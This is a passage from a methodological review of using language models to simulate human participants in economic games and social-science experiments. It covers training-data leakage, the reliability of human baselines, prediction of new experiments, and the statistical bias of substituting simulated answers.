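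They also reported what they call collective bias, where some names won more often than others even when individual agents had shown no preference at the start. A committed minority of agents who always used a different name could overturn an established convention if there were enough of them.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that models may have learned from published research how such games go, a problem of contamination that they call "data leakage". They gave the game's description to 14 models and asked whether it resembled anything in social science, what to do after a match, and how the game would end. Most identified a coordination game and said that a player should repeat a successful choice, but fewer predicted that everyone would converge. Barrie and Törnberg argue that agents would produce the same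 data whether they worked out a convention or acted on what they learned in training, so researchers can't tell from convergence which happened. They also doubt that disguising the game would help, since a model can recognize the game's structure even when the symbols are unfamiliar.

A second objection was that the result is trivial because the simulation's code limits an agent's options to the most recently matched name, which makes later matches on that name likely.

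Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that this rule is a standard part of the naming game and doesn't make agreement across a group trivial. Different pairs will first match on different names, and if each pair stuck to its own, the group would never agree. They also asked models whether they were playing one person or a population. The models always answered one person, so they can't have been following a script for how populations converge. A script that ends in a stable convention also can't explain why minorities overturned conventions, or why groups of Llama 3.1 agents sometimes abandoned one convention for another with no minority present.

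The reply is convincing against the idea that models had memorized the outcome. No published paper could tell them which letter would win. The results on minorities support this too. In human experiments, a minority of about 25% is enough to change a convention, and the models needed anything from 2% to 67%. Models that were repeating the human finding should have come closer to 25%. (This also counts against using them to predict when people would change a convention.)

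The evidence is less convincing against the possibility that the agents' individual moves come from what they have read. In one set of runs with two names, agents repeated a successful name 99.4% of the time and switched after a failure 97.3% of the time. A simple program following that rule could also reach consensus. The models might have taken the rule from texts on coordination games or worked it out from the payoffs in the prompt, and we can't tell which from the experiment. Flint Ashery and colleagues rightly note that recognizing a game doesn't prove that a model uses what it has read about the game, but it doesn't prove the opposite either.

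How much recall matters depends on the claim. The convergence happened, and it would be just as important to anyone who deploys groups of language models if the agents' habits came from textbooks. It would, however, be much weaker evidence about how human conventions form, and the original paper expressly does not treat the models as stand-ins for people. Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that recall is more of a risk in other games. In their informal tests of the ultimatum game, most models' answers attributed their choices to the existing literature.

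### The shuffled names

SILICA's own naming game at first seemed to support Barrie and Törnberg. Six models reached a convention after 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the software could register one. Bin Tareaf had kept the full record for five of them, and in all five, both agents chose the first name in the list in each of the first twenty interactions. An agent picking at random would choose that name one time in ten. A standard naming-game program without a language model needs a median of 2,076 interactions to reach a convention. Bin Tareaf concluded that the models were retrieving a convention rather than forming one.

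But every agent had received the same ten names in the same order, and whenever the software couldn't read a reply, it recorded the first name on the list. Agents that all pick the first name will agree at once, regardless of what their training data contained about conventions. Bin Tareaf therefore shuffled the names separately for each agent and replaced unreadable replies with a random name.

Seven of the eight models Bin Tareaf retested still reached a convention in every run, but the five fast ones now took 75 to 129 interactions. Gemma 2 took 250, up from 130. Qwen2.5-7B converged in only two of three runs and took at least 14 times as long as before. The fixed order had been hiding how the agents adjusted to each other, so he withdrew his first explanation.

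The five fast models and Gemma 2 also settled on the same name as before, even though it no longer came first for every agent. They must have shared a preference for the name itself. Flint Ashery and colleagues saw something similar when they let agents choose from the whole alphabet. The agents overwhelmingly picked A, and the group always converged on it. Shared preferences among copies of one model are thus a third explanation for fast agreement, besides negotiation and knowledge of the experiment. These preferences come from training, but not from reading about naming games, so a model could have them without recognizing the experiment.

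Flint Ashery and colleagues shuffled the names for each player at every interaction, so the list-order problem doesn't affect the original study. The shuffled control doesn't settle their dispute with Barrie and Törnberg, because an agent that adjusts to its partners may still be using a rule it learned from research on coordination.

### Models that have not read the experiment

People can be contaminated too. Barrie and Törnberg point to research in which economics students were more likely than others to reach equilibrium outcomes, and the human baseline for the 11–20 game consists entirely of economics students. But an experimenter can recruit people who have never taken an economics course, while there is no equivalent group among ordinary language models.

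The PIMMUR auditors suggest using models trained only on old text, which can't contain experiments run after it was written. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), one of the largest is Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English published before 1930. Its developers avoided using modern AI tools to read the scanned pages because these tools can insert present-day facts into old documents.

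If such a model refused low offers in the ultimatum game, it could not be repeating the laboratory results. If it accepted them, the result would be harder to interpret. Talkie is much smaller than the leading models and learned from text published before 1930, while the human baselines come mostly from university students decades later. A mismatch could mean that modern models' apparent success depends on contamination, but it could also reflect Talkie's limited ability or a real difference between the two populations.

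## When is the human baseline the one at fault?

The human result is not always correct, although comparisons of models with people usually treat it that way. Some published effects disappear when researchers repeat the experiment, some averages hold only for the people sampled, and researchers can misinterpret what an accurate number measures.

### How often human results replicate

In *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics* (2016), Camerer, Dreber and colleagues repeated 18 experiments published in two leading economics journals between 2011 and 2014. They recruited enough people for about a 92% chance of detecting each effect if it was as large as originally reported. Only 11 of the 18 experiments (61%) again produced a significant effect in the same direction. In *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science* (2018), Camerer,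 Dreber and colleagues repeated 21 experiments with samples about five times the original size, and 13 (62%) replicated. Effects in the repeat experiments averaged 66% of their original size in the economics project and about 50% in the other.

A much larger project has since found lower replication rates. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) tested 274 claims from 164 papers. About 49% of the papers replicated, and the median effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.25 to 0.10. The rate for economics was 42.5%, but it covers only 24 papers and isn't limited to laboratory experiments, so it doesn't overturn the earlier 61%.

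These rates describe effects, meaning differences between conditions or relationships between variables. Many baselines for economic games are averages instead, such as the 28% that dictators give away, and they come from pooling many experiments. A researcher whose model gives away 50% can't blame the replication crisis. The excuse is more plausible when the baseline is one published effect, especially one that was barely significant. In the economics project, seven of the eight experiments with an original p-value below 0.01 replicated, compared with four of the other ten. (The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if there were no real effect.)

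SILICA's baselines for the bargaining games come from meta-analyses, but Bin Tareaf notes that its baseline for punishment in the public-goods game comes from a single experiment by Fehr and Gächter. He also found that two of the ten percentages in his human baseline for the 11–20 game had been copied incorrectly, and corrected them. Copying errors are easy to rule out, and researchers should do so before looking for a deeper explanation.

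### Which people the baseline describes

The punishment result also varies from place to place. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran nearly the same game in 16 cities. In some of them, including Athens and Muscat, players often punished the highest contributors, and punishment increased cooperation much less. A model whose contributions don't rise when punishment is possible may therefore resemble some human groups, even though it doesn't match the published baseline.

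Behavior in the ultimatum game varies even more. Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the game in 15 small-scale societies for *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001), and average offers ranged from 26% of the stake among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The Machiguenga almost never refused even low offers, while the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea sometimes refused offers of more than half.

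Most human baselines don't include people like the Machiguenga. *The Weirdest People in the World?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010) reported that 96% of participants in leading psychology journals came from Western industrialized countries, which have 12% of the world's population. If a model given the persona of a Machiguenga farmer offers 26% in the ultimatum game, it matches the Machiguenga average, but a comparison with the pooled average of 40% would count its answer as an error. Cultural variation doesn't explain the offers of 2% to 6% that three models made in Polachek and colleagues' experiment, which were far below the average of every society in Henrich's study.

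Human studies can disagree within one country too. Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*, simulated several American experiments on partisan favoritism, where people give more money to members of their own party than to those of the other. In a dictator game from 2014, Democrats gave fellow Democrats about $0.66 more than they gave Republicans. A 2019 study by Whitt and colleagues found a larger gap. They suggested that Americans had become more partisan, but the studies also differed in their instructions and recruitment.

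Moon and colleagues used base models with long life stories as personas, told each simulated subject what year it was, and gave it the instructions from the study being simulated. With Mistral Small, the gap among simulated Democrats rose from $0.86 in the 2014 setup to $2.60 in the 2019 setup. Personas with only demographic answers produced a similar increase, from $0.79 to $2.21, so the life stories don't explain it. A researcher who compared the 2019 simulation with the 2014 baseline would conclude that the model exaggerates partisanship about fourfold, but much of the difference may come from the choice of baseline.

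Moon and colleagues argue that simulations can help identify which details of a study caused human results to differ. Simulations can suggest candidates, but all the original studies appeared before these models did, so the models' training data may include both the results and Whitt and colleagues' explanation. To separate the effect of the year from that of the wording, researchers would have to give both sets of instructions to people recruited in the same way at the same time.

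### Generosity or confusion

Researchers agree fairly well on what people do in the public-goods game but not on why. Many players are conditional cooperators, meaning they give more when others do, and researchers usually attribute this to a concern for fairness. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, tested this explanation by having people play with computers, so that nobody else could benefit from their contributions. The players still divided into the same types. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* reports that about 50% looked like conditional cooperators both in this experiment and in an earlier one by Ferraro and Vossler, although the participants had answered questions meant to make sure they understood the rules.

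Computers can't benefit from fairness, so some of the people who contributed in public-goods games with computers probably misunderstood how to earn the most money. If so, the well-known decline in contributions over repeated rounds may happen because players discover their mistake. *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, by Burton-Chellew and West, supports this explanation with data from 237 public-goods games.

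Both experiments with computers were small, with 40 and 72 participants, and other researchers have challenged the conclusion. In two newer experiments, participants had to pass a quiz about the incentives before they could start. Only 2.5% to 4% still misunderstood the game, and the researchers concluded that contributions to other people mostly reflect concern for them. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) dispute that conclusion in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*. A compulsory quiz may also remove confusion that was present in older experiments, so we can't infer from the low figure how many of the original players were confused. However, in another experiment, researchers told some participants which strategies would maximize their own income and the group's, and found no significant change in contributions.

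The dispute is unresolved, and how much it matters depends on the claim. The human baseline is still valid for predicting what people will do in a public-goods game, because confusion is part of how people behave. It may be too high as a measure of how much they care about others. Most models in SILICA matched people's first-round contributions, but if some of those contributions are mistakes, the match is poor evidence that models share people's sense of fairness. If people and models each played some games with people and others with computers, the difference in contributions would show how much of each group's giving depends on somebody benefiting.

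### Human answers written by models

A newer problem with online samples is that participants can let a language model answer for them. In Zhang, Xu and Alvero's *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025), 34% of participants from the recruitment platform Prolific said they had used a language model to help with open-ended questions. The share is probably lower in economic games, since choosing an amount takes less effort than writing a paragraph. But software can now complete an entire survey. For *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), Sean Westwood built an AI agent that passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. The usual checks therefore wouldn't catch such agents, though this result doesn't show how many participants use them.

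These answers make models look more human than they are. Suppose that people give away 28% in a dictator game, a model gives 50%, and the same model secretly supplies a tenth of the "human" answers. The measured human average becomes

$$0.9\times 28+0.1\times 50=30.2,$$

and the gap shrinks from 22 points to 19.8. If participants use models similar to the one under test, their answers can hide a disagreement but can't create one.

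Baselines collected before about 2022 don't have this problem, but they have had more time to end up in training data. New data from a supervised laboratory session would avoid both problems, although they too could end up in training data once published.

### Effects that only the models find

When a model finds an effect that the human study didn't, either result could be wrong. The best test case is *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024), which repeated 156 experiments from psychology and management journals with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. Depending on the model, 73% to 81% of the main effects replicated. But when the original study had found no significant effect in people, the models found one 68% to 83% of the time. The paper suggests that the models could be revealing real effects that the human studies missed, because simulated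 data contain less noise, or that they could be overestimating effects.

Both explanations are possible, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose an experiment compares two groups of $n$ people, and measure differences in standard deviations of people's answers. The standard error of the difference between the groups is

$$\sqrt{2/n}.$$

With 50 people per group, the standard error of the difference between two group means is 0.2 standard deviations. A difference has to be about twice the standard error, or 0.39, to count as significant. If the true effect is 0.2, the study will detect it only about 17% of the time, so a null result is very weak evidence that the effect doesn't exist. This also helps explain why published effects shrink in replications, since a study this small can only get a significant result by overestimating an effect of 0.2 about twofold or more.

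Now suppose the treatment has no effect on people, but something in its wording shifts the model's answers by 0.06. With 5,000 simulated subjects per group, the standard error is 0.02, so the shift is three standard errors and the p-value is about 0.003. More runs would make the false result more significant, because the bias stays the same while the standard error shrinks. Reaching the same p-value takes fewer runs if the model's answers vary less than people's. If their standard deviation is a third as large, about 560 simulated subjects per group are enough.

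Real effects that the human studies missed probably can't explain all of the models' extra findings. If half of 100 hypotheses were right, with a true effect of 0.2, studies with 50 people per group would miss about 41 of the 50 real effects and correctly find nothing for about 47 of the 50 wrong hypotheses. Even a model that detected every real effect and no false ones would then find a significant effect in only 47% of the cases where the human studies found none. For that figure to reach 68% to 83%, about 71% to 85% of the hypotheses would have to be right, and more if the human studies were larger. That is a lot to assume when about half of published positive findings fail to replicate.

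An earlier version of the paper, which used only GPT-4, gives another reason for doubt. People showed a significant main effect in 76.7% of cases and GPT-4 in 86.5%. GPT-4 also showed one in 71.6% of the cases where people did not, which implies that it showed one in about 91% of the cases where they did. A significant result from GPT-4 was therefore only about 1.3 times as likely when the human study had found an effect as when it hadn't. Some of the human nulls were surely wrong, so this ratio somewhat understates how informative GPT-4 is, but its significant results are still weak evidence because it produces them most of the time in either case.

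Cui and colleagues cite the models' narrower confidence intervals as a sign of cleaner data. But the usual formula for a confidence interval around a correlation uses only the sample size and the correlation itself, so the narrower intervals may just reflect larger simulated samples.

Doubting the human studies can even make the models look worse. In the current version of the paper, the models' effects are two to three times as large as those in the original experiments. If the original effects are about twice their true size, as the replication projects suggest, the models' effects are four to six times too large. This is a rough estimate, because the projects repeated different experiments. Some of the excess may arise because the models' responses vary less, since dividing the same difference by a smaller standard deviation gives a larger standardized effect. Researchers should therefore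 report the raw difference as well.

Comparing effect sizes also reveals disagreements that significance tests miss. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) used three language models to simulate an experiment in which 522 people rated the accuracy of news headlines, some with AI-generated credibility labels and some without. The labels had a statistically significant effect on people and on all three models, but they accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in people's ratings, 0.2% in GPT-5.2's and 17% in a small Llama model's.

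The human study can also be at fault when people show an effect and the model does not. In *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024), persona-conditioned models reproduced 84 of 111 main effects from published experiments, but only 6 of 22 interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. Interactions take larger samples to detect and also replicate less often in human studies, so some of the 16 failures may be errors in the original studies. This explanation is less convincing when failures cluster around a subject. The models in Cui and colleagues' study did worse on experiments about race, gender and ethics, which the researchers attribute to training that makes models cautious about sensitive topics.

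A weak human study doesn't make the model's answer right. The study may have missed a real effect while the model produced one of the wrong size or in the wrong direction. Simulations are still useful for deciding which human results to check. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) call this approach simulate-then-validate in *This human study did not involve human subjects*. Checking an experiment that had 50 people per group would take about 430 per group. That sample gives a better than 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.2. If there is no effect, it gives about an 80% chance that an equivalence test will show that any effect is smaller than 0.2.

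## Can a model predict human behaviour that has not yet been measured?

The strongest reason to trust a model is that it correctly predicts an experiment whose human results can't have been in its training data or prompt. The model can't be reproducing the published result, and if the researchers register the prediction before collecting data, they can't have adjusted the prompt until the prediction matched the results. Predicting new experiments is also what most researchers want simulations for, since there is little reason to simulate an experiment that has already been run with people.

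A test of whether a model can predict new behaviour may use new people in an old game, new payoffs, or a completely different experiment. Success at one is weak evidence that the model will succeed at the others.

### New payoffs in a familiar game

*Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) starts from an experiment at a 2014 games festival in Barcelona. More than 500 visitors played one-round, two-player games, choosing each time to cooperate or defect. Both players got 10 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one cooperated, the cooperator got $S$ points and the defector got $T$. Varying $S$ from 0 to 10 and $T$ from 5 to 15 produced 121 games, including many versions of the prisoner's dilemma.

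The researchers had small versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral play each game 20 times with no persona. The gaps below are root-mean-square differences in cooperation across the 121 games, in percentage points:

| | Average cooperation | Gap from people | Gap from Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48% | – | 31 |
| Llama | 40% | 18 | 30 |
| Qwen | 57% | 25 | 19 |
| Mistral | 72% | 30 | 43 |

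Llama was closest to people, with a correlation of 0.89 across the games, and Qwen was closest to the equilibrium, with a correlation of 0.93. Like people, Llama cooperated at a distinctly high rate only when $S$ was at least as large as $T$, so that a lone cooperator didn't end up behind the defector. This departs from theory, which predicts full cooperation even when $S$ is 6 and $T$ is 9, because cooperating then earns more whatever the other player does.

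The match took a lot of tuning. When Llama just named its choice, its cooperation looked almost random. The human pattern became clear only after the researchers made Llama compare the payoffs step by step and used Qwen to discard answers with faulty logic. They chose the versions of both procedures that produced the most cooperation in the games where $S$ was at least $T$, which is also where people cooperate most. Those are only 21 of the 121 games, so this choice doesn't directly explain the fit in the other 100. But the human results had been public since 2016, and the researchers singled out Llama after comparing three models with those results.

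They then had Llama play 320 new games, with $S$ and $T$ anywhere from 0 to 20. Some of its predictions differ clearly from game theory. If $S$ and $T$ are both 20, 60% of players cooperate in equilibrium, while Llama cooperates at a high rate. If both are 3, the equilibrium they use is full cooperation, while Llama is close to random. They registered a design for testing these predictions on people, but the paper reports no human results for the new games. It therefore shows that Llama fits old data well, but doesn't yet show that it can predict behaviour in new games.

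### Games drawn at random

Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, tested their predictions on people. They began with the 11–20 game and wrote ten personas, most of which describe how many steps ahead a player thinks. GPT-4o played each persona 100 times. Manning and Horton then looked for the mixture of personas whose requests best matched those of Arad and Rubinstein's 108 students. A persona that varies between one and three steps received 47% of the weight, one that varies between zero and five steps received 34%, and *Homo economicus* received none.

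A large enough set of personas can easily fit a single dataset, so Manning and Horton tested their mixture of reasoning personas on Arad and Rubinstein's two variants of the game. The mixture cut plain GPT-4o's error by 84% on one variant and 71% on the other. They also tested personas that have nothing to do with strategy. Ten personas that each always pick one number fitted the original game perfectly but did worse than plain GPT-4o on both variants. A set of historical figures fitted even the original game poorly.

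For the main test, Manning and Horton created 883,320 games by varying six features of the 11–20 game, such as the range of numbers, the size of the bonus and the rule for winning it. They drew 1,500 of these games at random and registered their predictions before recruiting 4,500 people, of whom they kept 4,249, to play one game each, about three per game. They had fixed the mixture of personas months earlier on the students' data and didn't tune the personas on any of these games.

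Random sampling matters because researchers who choose their own test games may choose ones that suit the model. Here, average accuracy in the sample is an estimate of average accuracy across the whole population of games. To compare predictors $A$ and $B$, Manning and Horton calculated

$$\bar\Lambda=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\frac{1}{m_s}\sum_{j=1}^{m_s}\left[\log P_A(y_{sj})-\log P_B(y_{sj})\right],$$

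where $y_{sj}$ is the choice of person $j$ in game $s$, $m_s$ is the number of people who played that game, and $n$ is the number of games. If $A$ gave the chosen number a probability of 30% and $B$ gave it 20%, that choice contributes $\log 1.5$. Three people can't reveal how people in general play a particular game, but the average over nearly 1,500 games is precise.

On this measure, the personas gave people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as plain GPT-4o did. They also did 1.38 times as well as the Nash equilibrium and 1.48 times as well as the cognitive hierarchy model, a standard behavioral model in which players differ in how far ahead they think. (The comparison with the cognitive hierarchy model was the only one they hadn't registered in advance.)

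However, those benchmarks were weak. The personas did only 1.22 times as well as a uniform guess, which gives every permitted number the same probability. The uniform guess therefore beat plain GPT-4o, the Nash equilibrium and the cognitive hierarchy model. The score heavily penalizes confident mistakes, so some of the personas' advantage over plain GPT-4o probably comes from spreading their answers out. But the personas' most likely choice was correct for 24% of participants, compared with about 9% for a random pick, so they did contain information about people. These results are good evidence of modest predictive ability across a large family of games.

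### Profiles from earlier experiments

Manning and Horton took their personas from a theory of strategic reasoning. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (Na, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead drew them from people's earlier behavior. One language model read records of past games and rated each player from 0 to 10 on features such as how sharply they cut their contributions after others failed to contribute. A second model played new games using these profiles. The researchers kept the features that brought simulated results closest to human ones, then tested them against different people playing under different rules.

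They did this for public-goods games, three-party bargaining and Manning and Horton's variations on the 11–20 game. The human studies became public after the models' reported training cutoffs, which makes recall of the results unlikely. On the scale below, 0 is the score of an uninformed guess and 100 is roughly how well a second human sample would match the first:

| Game | No profile | Best general-purpose persona | Best single feature | All features |
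|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | −1.0 | 18.6 | 65.5 | 62.5 |
| Bargaining | 40.5 | 50.8 | 77.5 | 53.1 |
| 11–20 variations | 12.2 | 37.1 | 73.5 | 70.8 |

Personas with one well-chosen feature did much better than general-purpose personas built from demographics or survey answers, and adding all the other features did not clearly help. The ranking of features also stayed much the same under the new rules, so earlier experiments can help a researcher decide what to put in a persona.

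But the score of 73.5 for the 11–20 variations compares choices pooled across all games with the same kind of bonus rule, so it can miss large errors in individual games. If people asked for high numbers in one game and low numbers in another, and the model did the reverse, the pooled distributions could match perfectly even though the model was wrong about both games. When Na and colleagues scored the simulated choices separately for each set of payoffs, the model did better without a profile. Their profiles therefore improved the match to pooled choices but not the predictions of how people respond to a particular change in the rules. Personas can pass this stricter test, as they did in Manning and Horton's study, which scored every choice within its own game.

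Profiles also transferred poorly between types of games. The best feature from the 11–20 variations lowered the score for public-goods games to −68.0, far worse than using no profile. Transfer sometimes helped, as when public-goods profiles improved simulations of the 11–20 variations, but no transferred profile did as well as one built from the same type of game.

### New people in a known game

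Simulated players' choices can also serve as training data for a simpler program that predicts people's choices. *Can LLMs Replace Economic Choice Prediction Labs?* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) tried this with a persuasion game. In each of ten rounds, an automated travel agent sees seven reviews of a hotel and shows the player one of them. The player decides whether to go, and earns a point for going to a good hotel or avoiding a bad one. The agent earns a point whenever the player goes, so the player has to learn how much to trust it.

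The researchers trained predictors on simulated players or on up to 110 real ones, and tested them on 100 other people. With 4,096 players simulated by Qwen-2-72B, the best predictor predicted 79.1% of decisions correctly and beat the same predictor trained on 110 people. Giving the simulated players varied one-sentence personas, such as an optimist or someone who cares about location, reduced the number of players needed to reach a given accuracy.

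This result is useful but depends heavily on the model. The same number of players simulated with Chat-Bison, an older Google model, gave 76.0%, and Llama-3-8B gave 71.9% or less. A baseline that used only how positive each review was, ignoring the history of the game, reached 76.6%. A researcher without human data could not have known that Qwen was the model to use.

Predictors trained only on simulated players were also significantly worse calibrated, meaning their stated probabilities matched the actual frequencies less well. They could be better at guessing whether somebody would go to the hotel but worse at estimating how likely it was. Combining human and simulated data gave the best accuracy and calibration. The test used the same automated agents as the training data, so it shows that simulated players can help predict new people in a known game, but not that they can predict behavior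 in a new one.

### Effects in survey experiments

The largest test on completely different experiments comes from surveys. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, collected 70 preregistered experiments on nationally representative American samples. They had GPT-4 answer as a range of Americans under each experimental condition, and used the difference in answers between conditions as the predicted effect. The predictions correlated at 0.85 with the measured effects, at least as high as human forecasters' predictions. For unpublished studies, which GPT-4 couldn't have read, the correlation was 0.90.

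The final version, published in 2026 with Ashokkumar as lead author, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. It again found high correlations for studies that weren't public when GPT-4's training data ended, so recall can't explain those correlations. But GPT-4 systematically overestimated effect sizes, as the models in Cui and colleagues' replications did.

A high correlation is compatible with large errors because it measures only whether predictions rise and fall in line with the results. Suppose a model's prediction for a true effect $e$ is always

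$$\hat e=0.15+2e.$$

The correlation is 1, but the model predicts 0.95 for an effect of 0.40, and predicts a beneficial effect of 0.05 where the actual effect is harmful, at −0.05.

A model can predict the wrong sign for small effects even without a consistent bias. If true effects follow a normal distribution around zero and their correlation with the model's predictions is 0.85, the model gets the sign wrong about 5% of the time for an effect one standard deviation from zero and about 37% of the time for an effect a fifth as large. The overall correlation stays high because it depends mostly on the large effects.

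Correlations also tend to be higher when the experiments differ widely. Predicting that a blunt message will have more effect than a subtle one is easier than ranking ten similar messages. This may be why the correlations were lower in a second collection of 15 megastudies (large experiments that compare many treatments for the same goal). Even there, GPT-4 did about as well as pooled expert forecasts. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, found the same for one large experiment on emotions and gender, where the correlation was 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for 119 experts. The correlation for GPT-3.5 was only 0.07, so good results with one model may not hold for another.

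These results support using a model to choose which treatments to test first, but not using its predicted effects to decide how many people to recruit. A researcher who relies on a prediction twice the true size will recruit only a quarter of the people required.

### Whether the obstacles are tractable

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, argue that researchers can overcome the five main obstacles to simulating people with language models: too little variety, systematic errors about particular groups, a tendency to please the user, human-like answers produced by non-human processes, and poor generalization to new contexts. They are optimistic mainly because most studies have used only a small fraction of the available remedies. Researchers could replace demographic labels with interviews, train models on data from past experiments,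 or ask a model to predict answers as an expert instead of playing a person. Anthis and colleagues think simulations are already good enough for pilot and exploratory studies, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false positives.

Some of these remedies have since worked. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments (*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*). After this training, their strongest model's predictions for completely unseen studies were 36% more closely aligned with human answers. In Jang and colleagues' survey test, asking for the distribution of opinions instead of simulating each person halved the error. But long interviews didn't improve Park and colleagues' predictions in economic games.

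The main objection is that few studies test anything new. Na and colleagues point out that evaluations often use well-known games, such as the ultimatum game, under one established design, so they reveal little about whether a model can predict behaviour when the rules change. Anthis and colleagues similarly note that most evaluations use the best-known measures and the most studied populations. This makes it hard to tell whether a model has learned something general about people. A model that gets the right answer by a process unlike the one people use may do well on every familiar experiment but fail on a new one.

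Manning and Horton's random sampling at least lets researchers measure generalization, and it takes few resources for the number of games it covers. But researchers have to define the population of games in advance and still need thousands of human participants. The resulting confidence intervals apply only to average accuracy across that population. They don't guarantee an accurate prediction for any single game, and they don't cover the dictator game, which is outside the population.

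## When can simulated answers be used in a statistical estimate about people?

A model can predict people fairly well on average and still be wrong about the number a researcher wants, such as how much more women give than men. The likely size of the error and its importance depend on how the researcher uses the simulated answers.

Hullman and colleagues distinguish three uses of simulated answers. In the first, researchers substitute them for human answers, usually after showing that the model matched people in a related experiment. In the second, they simulate many possible studies, choose the most promising and run those on people. In the third, statistical calibration, they collect human answers, have the model predict the same people's answers, and use the pairs to remove the model's bias from an estimate. Hullman and colleagues argue that calibration can support confirmatory research,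 which tests a hypothesis stated in advance, but substitution can't. Exploratory research, which looks for hypotheses, can tolerate more error because a human study follows.

### Substituting simulated answers for human ones

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, set out two conditions for substitution. They mostly discuss models that label texts, such as news headlines, but treat simulated subjects as the same problem, with the experiment's instructions as the text and the human answer as the correct label.

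The first condition is no training leakage, meaning the experiments used to check the model must not overlap with its training data in a way that makes it look more accurate than it is. Researchers can meet this condition by using experiments newer than the model or, as Manning and Horton did, by drawing experiments at random from a defined population.

The second condition is that the model's errors leave the estimated quantity unchanged. Small errors, or errors that average out to zero, aren't enough. Suppose that women give 30 on average in a dictator game and men give 25, and that the model's answers are 3 too high for women and 3 too low for men:

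| | People | Model | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 30 | 33 | +3 |
| Men | 25 | 22 | −3 |
| Average, equal groups | 27.5 | 27.5 | 0 |
| Gap between women and men | 5 | 11 | +6 |

The model gets the overall average exactly right and more than doubles the gap. In general, let $Z$ be 1 for women and 0 for men, and let the error be the model's answer minus the human one. The bias in the estimated gap is then

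$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Z,\text{error})}{\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

Half of the subjects are women with an error of 3, so the average of $Z$ times the error is 1.5. Because the average error is zero, the covariance is also 1.5. The variance of $Z$ is 0.25, and $1.5/0.25=6$.

If the model's answers were 12 too high for everybody, the covariance would be zero and the estimated gap would be correct, even though each answer would be much further off. A comparison between two experimental conditions works the same way, with $Z$ marking the condition. Perkowski finds, in an analysis summarized by Hullman and colleagues, that substitution gives the right treatment effect if the model's bias is the same in both conditions. This is a strong assumption because the two conditions need different prompts, and even a change of layout can shift a model's behavior.

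High accuracy doesn't guarantee a good estimate. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which a model labeled 90% of cases correctly. A regression that used its labels was off by roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. Ludwig and colleagues prove that when a researcher knows nothing about the pattern of a model's errors, substituting its output for human data is safe for every possible analysis only if the model makes no errors.

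In the headline experiment by Hoq and Weninger, three language models understated a partisan gap. On a scale from 0 to 10, people rated headlines that suited their own politics 0.50 points more accurate than headlines that suited the other side. The gap was 0.43 for GPT-5.2, 0.18 for Gemma 2 and about zero for a small Llama model. Yet Gemma predicted how credibility labels would change the ratings of different headlines almost as well as GPT-5.2 did, with a correlation of 0.85 against 0.86. Researchers who validated Gemma on the labels and then used it to study partisanship would have underestimated the gap by nearly two thirds.

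The second condition is very hard to verify without the human data that the simulated answers are supposed to replace. To find out whether the model's errors differ between women and men, a researcher needs answers from real women and men, and the researcher can already estimate the gap from those answers.

Comparing several models or prompts does not solve this problem. Ludwig and colleagues had five models label financial headlines as good or bad news, with nine prompts each, and estimated how the labels related to later stock returns. The size and even the direction of the relationship depended on the model and prompt, so some of these estimates must be wrong. Estimates that agree could still be wrong, because models share much of their training data and therefore many of their errors.

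Yang (2026), in *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data*, makes a formal case for substitution. Under a list of assumptions, Yang proves that a model's expected squared error in predicting people's answers approaches

$$v+b^2,$$

where $v$ is the variance of human answers, which no predictor can remove, and $b$ is the model's remaining bias. If $b$ is small, the model is close to the best possible predictor.

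A nearly optimal predictor can still give a bad estimate. Suppose that answers within each group in the dictator game have a standard deviation of 20, so $v$ is 400. The errors of +3 and −3 raise the expected squared error to 409, only about 2% above the minimum, but they increase the estimated gap from 5 to 11. Yang's method also requires calibration data to estimate the bias. It excludes experiments unlike any in the training data, which are the ones researchers most want to simulate.

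### Choosing what to test on people

When researchers use a simulation only to choose which study to run, their final claim still rests on human data. The model's errors can lead them to waste money on a bad study or pass over a good idea.

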